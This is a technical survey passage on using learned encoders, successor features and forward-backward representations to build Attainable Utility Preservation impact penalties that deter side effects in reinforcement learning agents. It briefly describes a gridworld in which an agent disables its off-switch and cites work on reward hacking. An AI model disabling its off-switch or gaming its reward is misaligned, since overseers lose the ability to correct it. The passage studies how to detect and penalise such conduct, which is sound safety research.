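Anand and colleagues score a pair of frames by φ(x)ᵀWφ(y), where φ(x) is the list of latents for frame x and W is a learned matrix. They argue that this makes the latents of one frame linearly predictable from those of another, which they believe helps the encoder learn facts about objects. Linear structure suits AUP because its auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of latents. If some weighted sum is 1 when a block is alive and 0 when it is dead, the designer could in principle use that sum as a reward for keeping the block alive. If only a nonlinear probe can tell whether the block is alive, its death may raise a given weighted sum in some states and lower it in others.

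For a yes-or-no fact, a linear probe is a weighted sum with a cutoff, so a high score shows that some set of weights predicts the fact well. For positions, the probes in the Atari study learned separate weights for each possible value. A high position score therefore doesn't mean that a single weighted sum tracks the ball's position.

Random weights are also unlikely to resemble the probe's. Suppose an encoder has 256 latents, one of which is 1 if the block is alive and 0 if not, while the other 255 vary independently by about one unit. A probe can read the block's state perfectly, but in a sum with random weights between 0 and 1, the block contributes about 0.5 on average, while the other latents together vary by about 9.2. The best policy for this reward takes the agent wherever those other latents are high. If the block isn't visible from there, destroying it changes the reward for only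 the few steps before the agent leaves.

Zhang's experiments show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output. In one Breakout model, shifting the internal state along the probe's direction for the paddle changed the predictions about 16 times as much as an equal shift along the direction for the ball.

Using each latent as a separate auxiliary reward would give the block its own reward, but would require 256 auxiliary Q-functions. At γ = 0.97, permanently losing a block that would otherwise have stayed in view changes the Q-value for its reward by about 32, and averaging over all 256 rewards reduces this to 0.13. A compromise is to build 32 rewards from eight different latents each. The block would contribute about 0.5 to one of these rewards, while the other seven latents in it would together vary by about 1.5. Training the 32 Q-functions separately for a million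 steps each would still take more than six times as long as the original SafeLife run, so the agent would need a way to learn them together.

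## Are self-predictive encoders stable enough to define rewards?

A self-predictive encoder learns by predicting its own latents for the next state. It needs neither a decoder nor the negative examples that are hard to choose for SafeLife. It can collapse, because latents that never change are the easiest to predict, but one extra term in the loss largely prevents this. Encoders trained with that term have done well on dozens of simulated robot tasks. No published experiment appears to have measured side effects with a self-predictive encoder, so this evidence is indirect for AUP. There is also reason to doubt that such an encoder would record every object an agent could damage.

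### How the training works

The encoder φ turns a state s into latents φ(s). A second network, the predictor P, takes these latents and usually the agent's action a, and estimates the latents of the next state s′. The loss is the squared error

‖P(φ(s), a) − φ̄(s′)‖²

The bar marks the target encoder, a copy of φ whose output the prediction is trained to match. A stop-gradient keeps training from moving the target towards the prediction. The copy can also lag behind φ, usually through the moving average φ̄ ← τφ̄ + (1 − τ)φ, which Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bridging State and History Representations*. With τ = 0.999, about 37% of the old target remains after 1,000 updates. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an erratically changing target would make prediction impossible.

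Neither safeguard changes which encoder has the lowest loss. If φ gives every state the same latents c, the predictor can output c every time, and the error is ‖c − c‖² = 0. As with any collapsed encoder, the auxiliary reward is then constant and the penalty is zero. This collapse is harder to notice than an autoencoder's, because an autoencoder that collapses produces blurred images, while the self-predictive encoder's training loss looks perfect.

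Ni and colleagues conclude that self-prediction needs a second requirement, such as predicting the task reward. Predicting the task reward suits an agent that only has to do its task, but it does little to help the encoder represent things that the reward ignores.

### Why training need not end in collapse

A single latent is enough to see how the stop-gradient helps. Let the latent be k·x, where x is some fact about the state with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose x has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one step later. The best predictor multiplies the latent by 0.9, which leaves a loss of

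k²(1 − 0.9²) = 0.19k²

Without a stop-gradient, training can lower this loss by shrinking k, until k reaches zero and the latent carries no information. With a stop-gradient, k affects the loss only through the prediction. If the predictor multiplies by p, the gradient for k is 2p(p − 0.9)k. The gradient is zero at p = 0.9, so k stays constant once the predictor is fully trained. If the predictor overshoots to p = 1, k shrinks.

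Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that latents that start out different can never become the same if the predictor is always the best one for the current encoder and training uses a stop-gradient. They also tested this in 100 small, randomly generated environments with two latents each. Removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made the latents begin to align.

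The proof assumes that training can adjust each state's latents separately, that the predictor is linear, and that training steps are infinitely small. A real network shares its weights between states, and its predictor is always slightly out of date. So although the theorem shows that collapse is avoidable, a designer still has to check for it.

### Latents that grow more alike

In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on recordings of simulated robots that had explored without a task. They used both a stop-gradient and a slowly updated target. The latents never collapsed completely, but those of different states became increasingly similar during training.

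Even this mild collapse would weaken AUP's penalty. Suppose every state's latent vector has length 1, and the average cosine similarity between two random states rises from 0 to 0.9. The average squared distance between them, 2(1 − similarity), then falls from 2 to 0.2, so an auxiliary reward with random weights varies only about a third as much. The designer could compensate with a larger λ, but this would also magnify any errors in the auxiliary Q-function. The part that all states share may also add a large constant to the reward, as brightness did for the random projection. Some facts may disappear from the latents altogether, and rescaling can't recover them.

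The remedy is an orthogonality term, which Jajoo and colleagues add to the prediction loss with a coefficient c:

c · ‖Σ − I‖², where Σ is the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ over the data

I is the identity matrix, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The term is zero when every latent has a mean square of 1 and no two latents overlap. For two latents that are always equal and have a mean square of 1, every entry of Σ is 1 and the term is 2c. The full method, regularized latent dynamics prediction (RLDP), also rescales each state's latents to a fixed length, which improved average scores on all four robots tested.

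Similarity rose on all four robots without the orthogonality term and fell steeply with it at every coefficient tested. Even a coefficient of 0.01 gave a statistically significant improvement in returns over zero, and 1 worked best. In a plot of the latents for 10,000 evenly spaced positions in a simple navigation task, the encoder trained without the term gave similar latents to different positions and failed to capture the layout, while the one trained with it did much better.

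The term would also help to set the strength of an impact penalty. If Σ = I and the weights w have length 1, the mean square of the auxiliary reward is wᵀΣw = 1, whichever weights the designer draws. The reward's scale then no longer depends on the number of latents or the brightness of the screen, a dependence that made the earlier SafeLife comparisons hard to interpret.

### What the latents were good for

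Jajoo and colleagues tested these encoders in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent first trains on recorded behaviour without rewards. The experimenters then choose a reward, approximate it by a weighted sum of the latents, and run the policy the agent has already learned for that sum. This works well only if the reward is in or near the span of the latents.

Their main comparison includes an untrained network and two established methods, forward-backward representations (FB) and proto successor measures (PSM). Both methods train features to predict which states the agent will visit under many different policies. Each score below is an average over four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

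| Robot | Untrained network | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs) | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Pointmass (a dot on a plane) | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |

RLDP beat the untrained network on all 16 tasks, by factors of 2.3 to 4.9. When the Walker only had to stand, for example, RLDP scored 890 and the untrained network scored 392. Untrained networks did much worse here than in the curiosity experiments, but this is a weaker reason to avoid them in AUP, because AUP never has to reproduce a reward that someone else chose.

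A second experiment separated the two parts of the loss, using recordings that mix expert and mediocre behaviour. The scores are normalised returns, averaged over four runs.

| Training loss | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 49 | 55 | 98 |
| Orthogonality only | 51 | 56 | 95 |
| Both | 89 | 76 | 101 |

Prediction alone did no better than a loss that only makes the latents differ from each other. Combining the two produced the large gains on the first two robots.

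RLDP was competitive overall across 45 tasks on a simulated humanoid, but it did much worse than three rival methods on some of them. It scored 40 on one task about arm positions, where the rivals all scored above 250, and 5 on crouching, where they scored between 55 and 93. The policies, rather than the latents, may explain some of this. Still, such gaps matter more for an impact penalty than for a robot's average score. RLDP's results also varied between training runs. On the Quadruped walking task, it averaged 465 over four runs, with a standard deviation of 185.

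### Predicting the long run

RLDP predicts up to five steps ahead. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, extend the prediction to the whole discounted future. Their predictor T estimates the sum of all future latents under a given policy, with later ones counting for less. Its target uses the same trick as Q-learning, adding the next latents to the predictor's own estimate for the step after:

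‖T(φ(s), a, z) − φ̄(s′) − γ·T̄(φ̄(s′), a′, z)‖²

Here z identifies the policy, a′ is the action this policy takes in s′, and the bars again mark slowly updated copies. The loss can be computed from single recorded steps, so the agent never has to follow the policies whose futures it predicts. The full method trains two encoders that predict each other's latents. A state encoder with 256 latents feeds the predictor and usually the policy, and a task encoder with 50 latents, which AUP would use, defines the available rewards.

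Bagatella and colleagues prove that these encoders do not collapse either, under assumptions much like those of Tang and colleagues. Both predictors must be linear and optimal at every moment, each state must have its own adjustable latents, and training must be continuous. The covariance of the latents then never changes, so latents that start out varied stay varied. In practice, their algorithm adds an orthogonality term to both encoders instead of relying on the theorem.

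### Eight ways to train the features

They compared TD-JEPA with seven other methods on the same tasks. The first two columns show average returns out of 1,000 for the four robots above, with either camera images or the robot's exact measurements as input. The last two columns show success rates in OGBench, a set of maze and object-handling tasks.

| Method | What its features learn from | Robots, images | Robots, measurements | OGBench, images | OGBench, measurements |
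|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | staying similar from one step to the next | 293 | 591 | 31% | 15% |
| HILP | travel times between states | 391 | 620 | 33% | 38% |
| ICVF | values of reaching many goals | 439 | 619 | 25% | 31% |
| FB | future visits under many policies | 456 | 648 | 40% | 39% |
| BYOL | next latents | 514 | 619 | 40% | 26% |
| RLDP | next few latents | 526 | 610 | 39% | 27% |
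| BYOL-γ | latents of a random later state | 582 | 645 | 42% | 30% |
| TD-JEPA | all future latents under many policies | 629 | 661 | 41% | 38% |

When the methods learn from images of the robots, the four self-predictive ones rank in the top four. When they learn from exact measurements, all the methods score within 70 points of each other, and RLDP drops from third to seventh. On OGBench with measurements, FB and HILP do as well as TD-JEPA, while BYOL and RLDP fall well behind. Self-prediction therefore seems most useful when the encoder has to extract information from an image. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agents also learned from images, so the image results are closer to their setting.

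In a smaller but more direct comparison of self-prediction with contrastive learning, Bagatella and colleagues trained a version of TD-JEPA with a single encoder, then replaced its loss with a contrastive one. With images of the robots as input, the self-predictive version scored 598 and the contrastive one 437. With measurements as input, the scores were 658 and 586. On OGBench, the self-predictive version did better with images, and the two were about equal with measurements. This contrastive loss compares predicted future visits across a batch, so the result may not hold for the Atari encoders in the previous section.

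Tuning matters at least as much as the choice of method. After Bagatella and colleagues changed the architecture and tuned every method, RLDP scored 2.4 times as high with images as in an earlier version of the work by Jajoo and colleagues. TD-JEPA scored only 1.2 times as high as RLDP. Bagatella and colleagues tried up to six settings for each method and reported the best one for each environment. The strength of the orthogonality term mattered a lot, and its suitable range varied widely. In the OGBench mazes, they searched between 0.001 and 0.01 for BYOL but between 100 and 1,000 for RLDP.

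This is a practical problem for AUP. The designer of a zero-shot agent can choose the coefficient that gives the best returns. Choosing the coefficient that gives the least damage for an impact penalty would require a measure of damage, which AUP is supposed to do without. The designer could instead tune for latents that are varied and similar in quality from run to run, but nobody has shown that such latents also reduce side effects.

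### Would the latents include the vase?

Turner and colleagues want the agent to stay able to pursue the reward its designers intend but have not written down. Zero-shot tests come fairly close to this because they use rewards that were not used to train the encoder. But the tasks for the four robots concern only the robot's own speed, posture or position, and the scene contains nothing else that the robot could damage.

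The object-handling tasks in OGBench are more relevant. With images, TD-JEPA succeeded in 68% of attempts with a single cube but only 3% with two, and no other method did better with two. TD-JEPA's good average with images therefore comes mainly from mazes and the single cube. These results give little reason to expect good coverage in a scene full of objects, though they don't prove that the second cube is missing from the latents, since handling two cubes is also a harder control problem.

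Theory also gives a reason for doubt. Ni and colleagues show that an encoder that can predict the next observation can also predict its own next latents, but that the reverse need not hold. Suppose an encoder records only the robot's position. In an empty room, the next position follows from the current one and the action, so the loss is zero whether the vase is standing or broken. But if a crate in a corridor can stop the robot, an encoder that records the position must also record the crate, or its predictions will sometimes fail.

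Self-prediction therefore favours objects that affect something already in the latents. AUP can often protect these objects anyway through lost access. An encoder can omit a vase that affects nothing else, even though this is the one case where only direct encoding helps.

The orthogonality term makes the omission less likely, because each latent has to encode something different and an untouched vase is easy to predict. But any function of the robot's position is also easy to predict. A room with 600 reachable cells has 600 independent functions of position, enough to fill the 50 latents of TD-JEPA's task encoder or the 512 that Jajoo and colleagues used in their main comparison.

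Self-prediction looks most promising for handling SafeLife's random growth. Tang and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, training tends to favour the facts that carry over most strongly from one step to the next. Each fact counts in proportion to the square of its correlation with its own next value. If this correlation is 0.999 for a green block and 0.9 for a yellow cell near a spawner, the block counts only 1.2 times as much as the cell. Predicting the whole future widens the gap. Bagatella and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, training improves an approximation of all discounted future visits, in which a fact with correlation ρ has the weight ρ/(1 − γρ). With γ = 0.98, the weights are 47.6 for the block and 7.6 for the cell, so after squaring, the block counts about 39 times as much.

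Two things weaken this argument. First, walls never change, so their weight is 50, and an encoder with few latents may use all of those latents to identify the level. Second, the simple versions of both results assume that every move between two states is as likely as the reverse. Irreversible damage, which an impact penalty most needs to detect, breaks that assumption. Bagatella and colleagues can drop the assumption in theory, but only for a version of their method that is hard to train on recorded data.

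Other parts of this work transfer more easily. Jajoo and colleagues freeze their encoder before the agent learns any policy, as AUP does. They also prove that a low training loss limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best one if the reward is a weighted sum of the latents. That is a strong assumption in zero-shot reinforcement learning, but AUP satisfies it because it builds its rewards this way. The guarantee is weak, however, because it includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 1,100 at γ = 0.97, and because it limits the loss of return rather than the error in the difference between two actions.

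Some of these encoders may represent access to distant places poorly. Bagatella and colleagues used each method's estimates of future latents to plot how similar each position in a large maze looked to a goal. With BYOL, RLDP and HILP, a few positions far from the goal looked more similar to it than nearer positions did. An auxiliary Q-function with the same fault could underestimate the harm of blocking a corridor. TD-JEPA's plot did not have this problem. Its predictor also estimates the discounted sums of latents used to compute auxiliary Q-values, so 50 latents would not need 50 separately trained Q-functions.

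## Can successor features evaluate many auxiliary goals at once?

Successor features are the expected discounted sum of future latents under a given policy, which is also what TD-JEPA's predictor estimates. An agent that has learned them can compute the value of a new auxiliary reward with a few multiplications instead of training another Q-function. But they only sum the latents, so an encoder from one of the other families must still supply the base features. They also give the value under one particular policy, which can be much lower than the best value the agent could attain. No published impact penalty appears to use successor features, so the evidence about them is indirect.

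### From features to a penalty

Let φ(s) be the base features of a state, a list of d numbers. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s₀ and then follows some policy. The successor features of that policy are

ψ(s₀, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

An auxiliary reward built on these features is a weighted sum, φ(s)·w. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the expectation:

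Q(s₀, a) = E[φ(s₀)·w + γφ(s₁)·w + …] = ψ(s₀, a)·w

For n weight vectors, the AUP penalty becomes

(λ / n) · Σᵢ |ψᵢ(s, a)·wᵢ − ψᵢ(s, no-op)·wᵢ|

where ψᵢ belongs to the policy that pursues the i-th reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces the idea to Dayan's work in 1993. In a small world, φ can have one entry per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. Then ψ is the expected discounted number of visits to each state. AUP's random gridworld rewards are weight vectors for these features. In 2017, Barreto and colleagues developed a version for general features to transfer learning between tasks that share an environment but have different rewards.

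The agent learns ψ with the same kind of update as TD-JEPA's predictor. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) starts the sum that defines ψ at the next state, not the current one. This drops a term that cancels in the penalty anyway and multiplies the penalty by 1/γ, an increase of about 3% at γ = 0.97.

As an example, take two latents and two auxiliary rewards, each with its own policy.

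| Auxiliary reward | ψ after the action | ψ after the no-op | Values | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| w₂ = (0, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 6) | 3 and 6 | 3 |

The average change is 2, so the agent pays 2λ.

### What a single policy misses

Suppose the agent had stored only the first policy. Its successor features are (4, 1) after the action and (5, 1) after the no-op, so the value of the second reward appears to be 1 in both cases. The average change falls from 2 to 0.5. The action has halved how much of the second reward the agent could get, but the average doesn't include this loss because the agent never tries to collect that reward when it follows the first policy.

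The main mistake to avoid when using successor features for AUP is treating the values of one fixed policy as optimal values. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes the AUP penalty as a distance between states, where each coordinate of a state is the optimal value of a different reward. With one fixed policy, each coordinate is only the value that policy obtains for that reward.

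The error can make the measured impact too small or too large. In the earlier corridor example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that waits one step and then walks to the cell gets a value of 6.56 from it. A policy of standing still never reaches the cell, so the policy's value doesn't change when a crate seals the corridor. But if two equally short routes lead to the cell and the policy always takes the left one, a crate on the left lowers the policy's value by the full 6.56, even though the agent could go right and lose nothing.

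The value of a fixed policy can show a side effect more clearly than the attainable value does. When the latent was 1 for a broken vase, breaking the vase changed the attainable value by only 0.9. Under a policy that leaves the vase alone, breaking it raises the value from 0 to 9 compared with waiting. Similarly, in the gridworld "Correction", an agent that only waits is off after two steps, so disabling the off-switch raises the value of a waiting policy from about 2 to 250. Successor features for doing nothing could therefore partly replace the nine-step look-ahead, and the agent could learn them from experience without a perfect simulator. A designer could add such a term to a penalty on attainable values, though nobody seems to have tried it.

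With a fixed policy, the designer doesn't even have to draw weights. If each weight comes from a standard normal distribution, the average change over very many auxiliary rewards approaches

0.8 · ‖ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, no-op)‖

where the double bars stand for the length of the vector. If breaking a vase changes one of 50 entries by 9 and leaves the others alone, this average is 7.2. Giving each latent its own auxiliary reward would produce an average of only 9/50, or 0.18. The shortcut doesn't work for attainable values, because each weight vector then has a different best policy.

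### Two ways to approach the attainable value

The more common remedy is to make the successor features depend on the weights. The network takes a weight vector z as an extra input, and the policy for z picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. That product is the policy's own Q-function for the reward φ(s)·z, and a policy that is greedy with respect to its own Q-function is optimal. If the network has learned ψ perfectly, the Q-values are exact for every reward in the span of the base features, which includes all of AUP's auxiliary rewards.

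Touati and colleagues found that agents did better when they trained only the product ψ(s, a, z)·z rather than the whole vector ψ. The network is then an ordinary Q-network that takes the reward's weights as an additional input. Adding an auxiliary reward still takes little compute, but the accuracy of its value now depends on how well the network generalizes between weight vectors, because the identity Q = ψ·w no longer provides that value.

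The alternative is to store the successor features of several policies and use whichever gives the highest value, a method called generalized policy improvement. For example, if a new reward has weights (1, 1), both policies in the table are worth 5 after the action. After the no-op, the first is worth 6 and the second 8. The best values are 5 and 8, so the change is 3, and the agent can compute it without learning anything new.

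If ψ is accurate, the best value among the stored policies can't exceed the best attainable value, because the agent could always follow the policy that gives it. The difference between two such values can still be too large or too small, since the stored policies may suit one situation better than the other. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that the search takes longer as the number of stored policies grows. This would hardly matter for AUP with 30 policies and 30 rewards, which need 900 dot products per action. Learning 30 useful policies is harder, though some could come from tasks the agent has already mastered, which Turner and colleagues suggested as a source of auxiliary Q-functions.

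### Which base features worked best

Touati and colleagues compared ten kinds of base features with forward-backward representations (FB), which learn their own features. Their tests were zero-shot, like RLDP's, and used recordings from three exploration methods. The experimenters usually revealed the rewards through 10,000 sample states. They used ten random seeds and 13 tasks in four environments: three simulated robots and a maze in which a moving point had to reach 20 different goals.

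FB reached 81% of the score of an agent trained on the task reward with the same recordings. Successor features on Laplacian features, which change as slowly as possible from one step to the next, came second with 74%. The table shows the published returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, averaged over tasks and recordings. It leaves out the tenth kind of features, which were trained on only one set of recordings and did poorly.

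| Base features learn from | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained network) | 16 | 225 | 311 | 534 |
| Rebuilding the state (autoencoder) | 5 | 444 | 384 | 468 |
| Guessing the action (inverse dynamics) | 6 | 579 | 563 | 164 |
| Predicting the next state | 10 | 589 | 447 | 529 |
| Predicting the next latents | 11 | 404 | 188 | 448 |
| Matching states close in time (contrastive) | 256 | 112 | 147 | 153 |
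| A compressed model of single steps | 584 | 439 | 152 | 306 |
| A compressed model of the explorer's future visits | 270 | 568 | 475 | 466 |
| Changing slowly (Laplacian) | 570 | 594 | 419 | 449 |
| Future visits under many policies (FB) | 482 | 640 | 533 | 506 |

Most of the encoders performed inconsistently. Inverse-dynamics features ranked first on the Cheetah but second worst on the Quadruped, where an untrained network ranked first. Contrastive features scored 736 in the maze with one set of recordings and below 20 with the other two.

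These results are limited evidence about SafeLife, partly because the agents received exact measurements. On camera images of similar robots, Laplacian features came last of the eight methods that Bagatella and colleagues compared. Every environment was also deterministic, unlike a SafeLife level with spawners. The order of the top two methods is uncertain too. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) reimplemented both from scratch in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*. FB scored higher on the Walker (400 to 228), but Laplacian features scored higher on the Quadruped (462 to 246).

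Theory gives some support to Laplacian features. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) showed that the same base features are best for three broad kinds of unknown task. These features are similar, but not identical, to Laplacian and FB features. The proof applies only to policies that stay close to a reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the ideal features. In general, they are the reward functions for which the choice of action makes the most difference to the value. This seems to suit the AUP penalty, which also measures a difference between actions. However, the criterion weights each situation by how often it occurs under the reference policy, so an accident that happens once in thousands of steps would count for little.

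### The maze, and a ring that needs only two features

Five of the encoders failed almost completely in the maze, scoring below 20. This matters for AUP because they failed without losing any information about the agent's position. The state already includes the agent's x and y coordinates. An autoencoder can rebuild the position from these alone, and a predictive model can forecast it from these and the velocity, so neither needs further features to do well in training. When Touati and colleagues plotted the autoencoder's features, the maze was recognizable.

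If the features are the agent's x and y position, every reward has the form ax + by. In a square maze, such a reward is highest in a corner, or along a whole side if one weight is zero. No choice of weights makes the middle of a room the best place to be, so the agent can't learn to go there.

An AUP agent with these base features would have the same gap. Nearly all of its auxiliary goals would be to reach corners, no matter how many weight vectors the designer drew. The agent could seal off the middle of a room and incur almost no penalty, as long as it could still reach the corners just as quickly. A probe would not reveal this problem, because it could decode the position perfectly from the features.

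A different pair of features avoids this. Take a ring of n positions on which the agent can step left or right. One feature per position would allow every possible goal but would need n features. Touati and colleagues show that two are enough to reach any position:

φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n))

To make position g the goal, use its own features as the weights. The reward at s is then

φ(s)·φ(g) = cos(2π(s − g)/n)

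which is 1 at g and falls steadily to its lowest value on the opposite side. On a ring of 12 positions, the reward one step from the goal is 0.87 and the reward directly opposite is −1, so the best policy takes the shorter way round. A grid needs one sine and one cosine in each direction, which makes four features for the 625 cells of a 25 by 25 grid. Random weights on these features can make any region the goal, whereas random weights on x and y favour the corners.

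These sines and cosines are the main Laplacian features of the grid. Training finds such features by minimizing the average of ‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖² over recorded steps, together with an orthogonality term. This objective also favors features that record irreversible damage, because they rarely change. Suppose a feature is +1 until a vase breaks halfway through a recording of 1,000 steps, and −1 afterwards. Its average squared change per step is 4/1,000, or 0.004. For an agent that moves at random around a ring of 25 cells, the slowest-changing feature of its position, scaled to the same variance, has an average squared change of 0.063. Training would therefore encode the vase before the position, provided that the recordings include the breakage, but it would encode the walls before either because they never change.

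### Forward-backward representations

FB needs no separate encoder. It learns two networks whose product estimates how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state:

future visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′)

The forward network F summarizes where the agent is heading after action a if it then follows the policy for z. The backward network B summarizes how an agent gets to s′. The estimate is relative to how often s′ occurs in the recordings. A policy's value for any reward r is the sum of its future visits multiplied by the reward at each state, so

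z = the average of r(s)B(s) over recorded states

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z

A designer can choose any auxiliary reward, calculate its z once, and compute the penalty from F(s, a, z)·z and F(s, no-op, z)·z.

Training F and B together also prevents one kind of collapse. Successor features can collapse because setting φ and ψ to zero everywhere satisfies their equation perfectly. Setting F and B to zero leaves a large error, since the agent must be in some state at every step. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* that the standard ways of learning successor features from pixels often end in collapse. AUP can avoid collapse without FB by freezing a tested encoder before learning ψ.

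With d latents, FB is exact only for rewards in the span of B, so it has the same kind of limit as successor features. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact version needs at least as many latents as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the error in the optimal Q-value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. An AUP designer can avoid many bad cases by using only rewards in the span of B.

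A more serious concern is that FB may not converge. F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't apply. In a toy environment with three states and three actions, FB still had visible errors after 100,000 training steps. Zheng and colleagues removed this circular dependence by learning future visits only for the policy that made the recordings. Their version was almost exact within 40,000 steps and scored 24% higher than FB on average across ten sets of tasks. For AUP, though, the change brings back the fixed-policy trap. A zero-shot agent only needs values good enough to pick a better action than the recorded policy would. AUP uses the values themselves, which would measure how well the recorded policy would do on each auxiliary goal rather than how well the agent could do.

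FB's estimates also depend on the recordings it learns from. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, found that FB overestimates the value of actions missing from its data, and that its estimates rise as the data get smaller or less varied. When they removed every leftward move from a set of maze recordings, FB could no longer reach either of two goals, although the remaining moves were enough to reach them. Their small datasets contained 100,000 steps, the same number that the SafeLife agent collected at random. If FB overestimated the value of an action but not of the no-op, the penalty would include that error.

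Jeen and colleagues fix this by lowering the values of unfamiliar actions, after which the agent reached both goals. In an AUP agent, this would add a penalty for any action that is rare in the recordings, whether or not it is harmful. This caution might be acceptable, but the no-op must be common in the recordings, because otherwise its value also falls and every familiar action looks like a large change.

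### Drawing the weight vectors

A zero-shot agent has to train on a set of weight vectors before it receives a task, and an AUP agent needs a set of weight vectors for its penalty. Research on choosing training vectors for zero-shot agents is therefore directly relevant to choosing the auxiliary goals for an impact penalty.

Touati and colleagues drew half of their vectors uniformly from all directions. They made the other half from randomly chosen recorded states, so that each of these vectors rewarded the agent for reaching one state. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) and *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) still use this mixture for FB.

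*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that successor features contain an assumption about which rewards are likely. The standard method is optimal on average if the reward at each state is an independent random number, much like the rewards in AUP's gridworld tests. The feature weights for these rewards follow a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the features' covariance. If an orthogonality term has made the latents uncorrelated and equally large, the designer can draw each weight from a standard normal distribution. The resulting reward is the part of a gridworld-style random reward that the latents can represent. This would be closer to the original AUP than the weights between 0 and 1 in the SafeLife experiment.

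Ollivier also considers rewards that vary smoothly over time, rewards for reaching a single state, and rewards scattered over a few states with random signs, and argues that a mixture of these is most likely to cover an unknown task. This argument seems to apply to AUP too, since nobody knows beforehand which kind of goal a given accident would interfere with.

Uniform directions work badly when there are many latents. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, prove that for a random direction of length 1, the variance in return between policies is on average

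(λ₁ + … + λ_d) / d

where λ₁ to λ_d (unrelated to the penalty strength) measure how much the policies' behaviour varies along each independent direction. An agent's body and surroundings allow only a limited range of behaviour, so the sum stays bounded while d grows. Most random goals then make all policies look about equally good, and noise hides the remaining differences.

The same dilution affects the penalty. In the fixed-policy average from before, a broken vase changes one entry of ψ by 9 and adds 7.2 to the penalty. If the network's estimate of each entry's change is off by about 0.1, a harmless action gets a false penalty of 0.56 with 50 latents, but 2.5 with 1,000. Changing the length of the weight vectors or adjusting λ doesn't help, because either one scales the vase's penalty and the false penalty by the same factor.

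Bendib and colleagues instead take weight vectors from the recordings. They cut out a random stretch of behaviour, add up its discounted features, scale the result to length 1, and fit a simple probability distribution to many such vectors. The agent then practises on vectors drawn from that distribution. This raised zero-shot scores by 20% on average across seven ways of learning features. Scores were better in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar in the other two. As the number of latents rose from 50 to 1,000, scores held up much better than those of agents that practised on uniform directions, which often failed almost completely. Mixing uniform directions back in usually made things worse. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) has since used the method with FB.

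All of these tests involved robots moving around. Bendib and colleagues also warn that the vectors under-represent behaviour that is rare in the recordings. An impact penalty that uses these vectors could therefore have too few goals involving objects that a random explorer seldom touches.

Taking weight vectors from recorded states would also help AUP by making the reward independent of each latent's sign. Suppose one latent depends only on whether a vase is intact, and the designer subtracts its average so that the intact and broken values have opposite signs. A weight vector copied from a state g with an intact vase then gives more reward for an intact vase than for a broken one. If encoder training had reversed the latent's sign, it would have reversed the weight's sign too, leaving their product unchanged.

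If all latent vectors have the same length, as in RLDP, the reward φ(s)·φ(g) is highest where the latents match those of g, so the best policy leads the agent to a view like the one in g. The vase is visible in that view, and breaking it permanently lowers the reward the agent can collect there. With random weights, the best view may not include the vase. The designer could take the goal states from runs in which the agent does nothing, so that few of them contain damage. These would be similar to the representative states that Krakovna and colleagues suggested for relative reachability. Researchers could test this approach in SafeLife with any of the encoders, and a network that takes the weight vector as an input could learn the values for all the chosen states together.

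### Existing uses in safety research

Published safety work with successor features deals with hazards that designers have already identified. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reuse old policies on a new task while obeying stated constraints, and keep the task's goals separate from the safety requirements. *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies systems in which a backup controller can take over when the main one risks breaking a constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) applies successor representations to agents that must respect a constraint while collecting reward.

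These methods use the same algebra as the penalty above, with one weight vector for the task and others for the costs. But someone has to supply the costs, whereas AUP's weight vectors don't have to represent any hazard.

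## What do the latents of a world model offer?

A world model is a set of neural networks that learns to predict what an agent will observe after each action. Its latents can define auxiliary rewards, as any encoder's can. The model can also generate imagined experience for learning the auxiliary Q-functions, and it can predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. No published experiment appears to have used a learned world model in an impact penalty, so the evidence is indirect. The nearest result is the gridworld agent with a nine-step look-ahead, which had a perfect simulator. Learned models make mistakes, often about small objects and rare accidents, both of which matter a great deal for side effects.

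### How the model works

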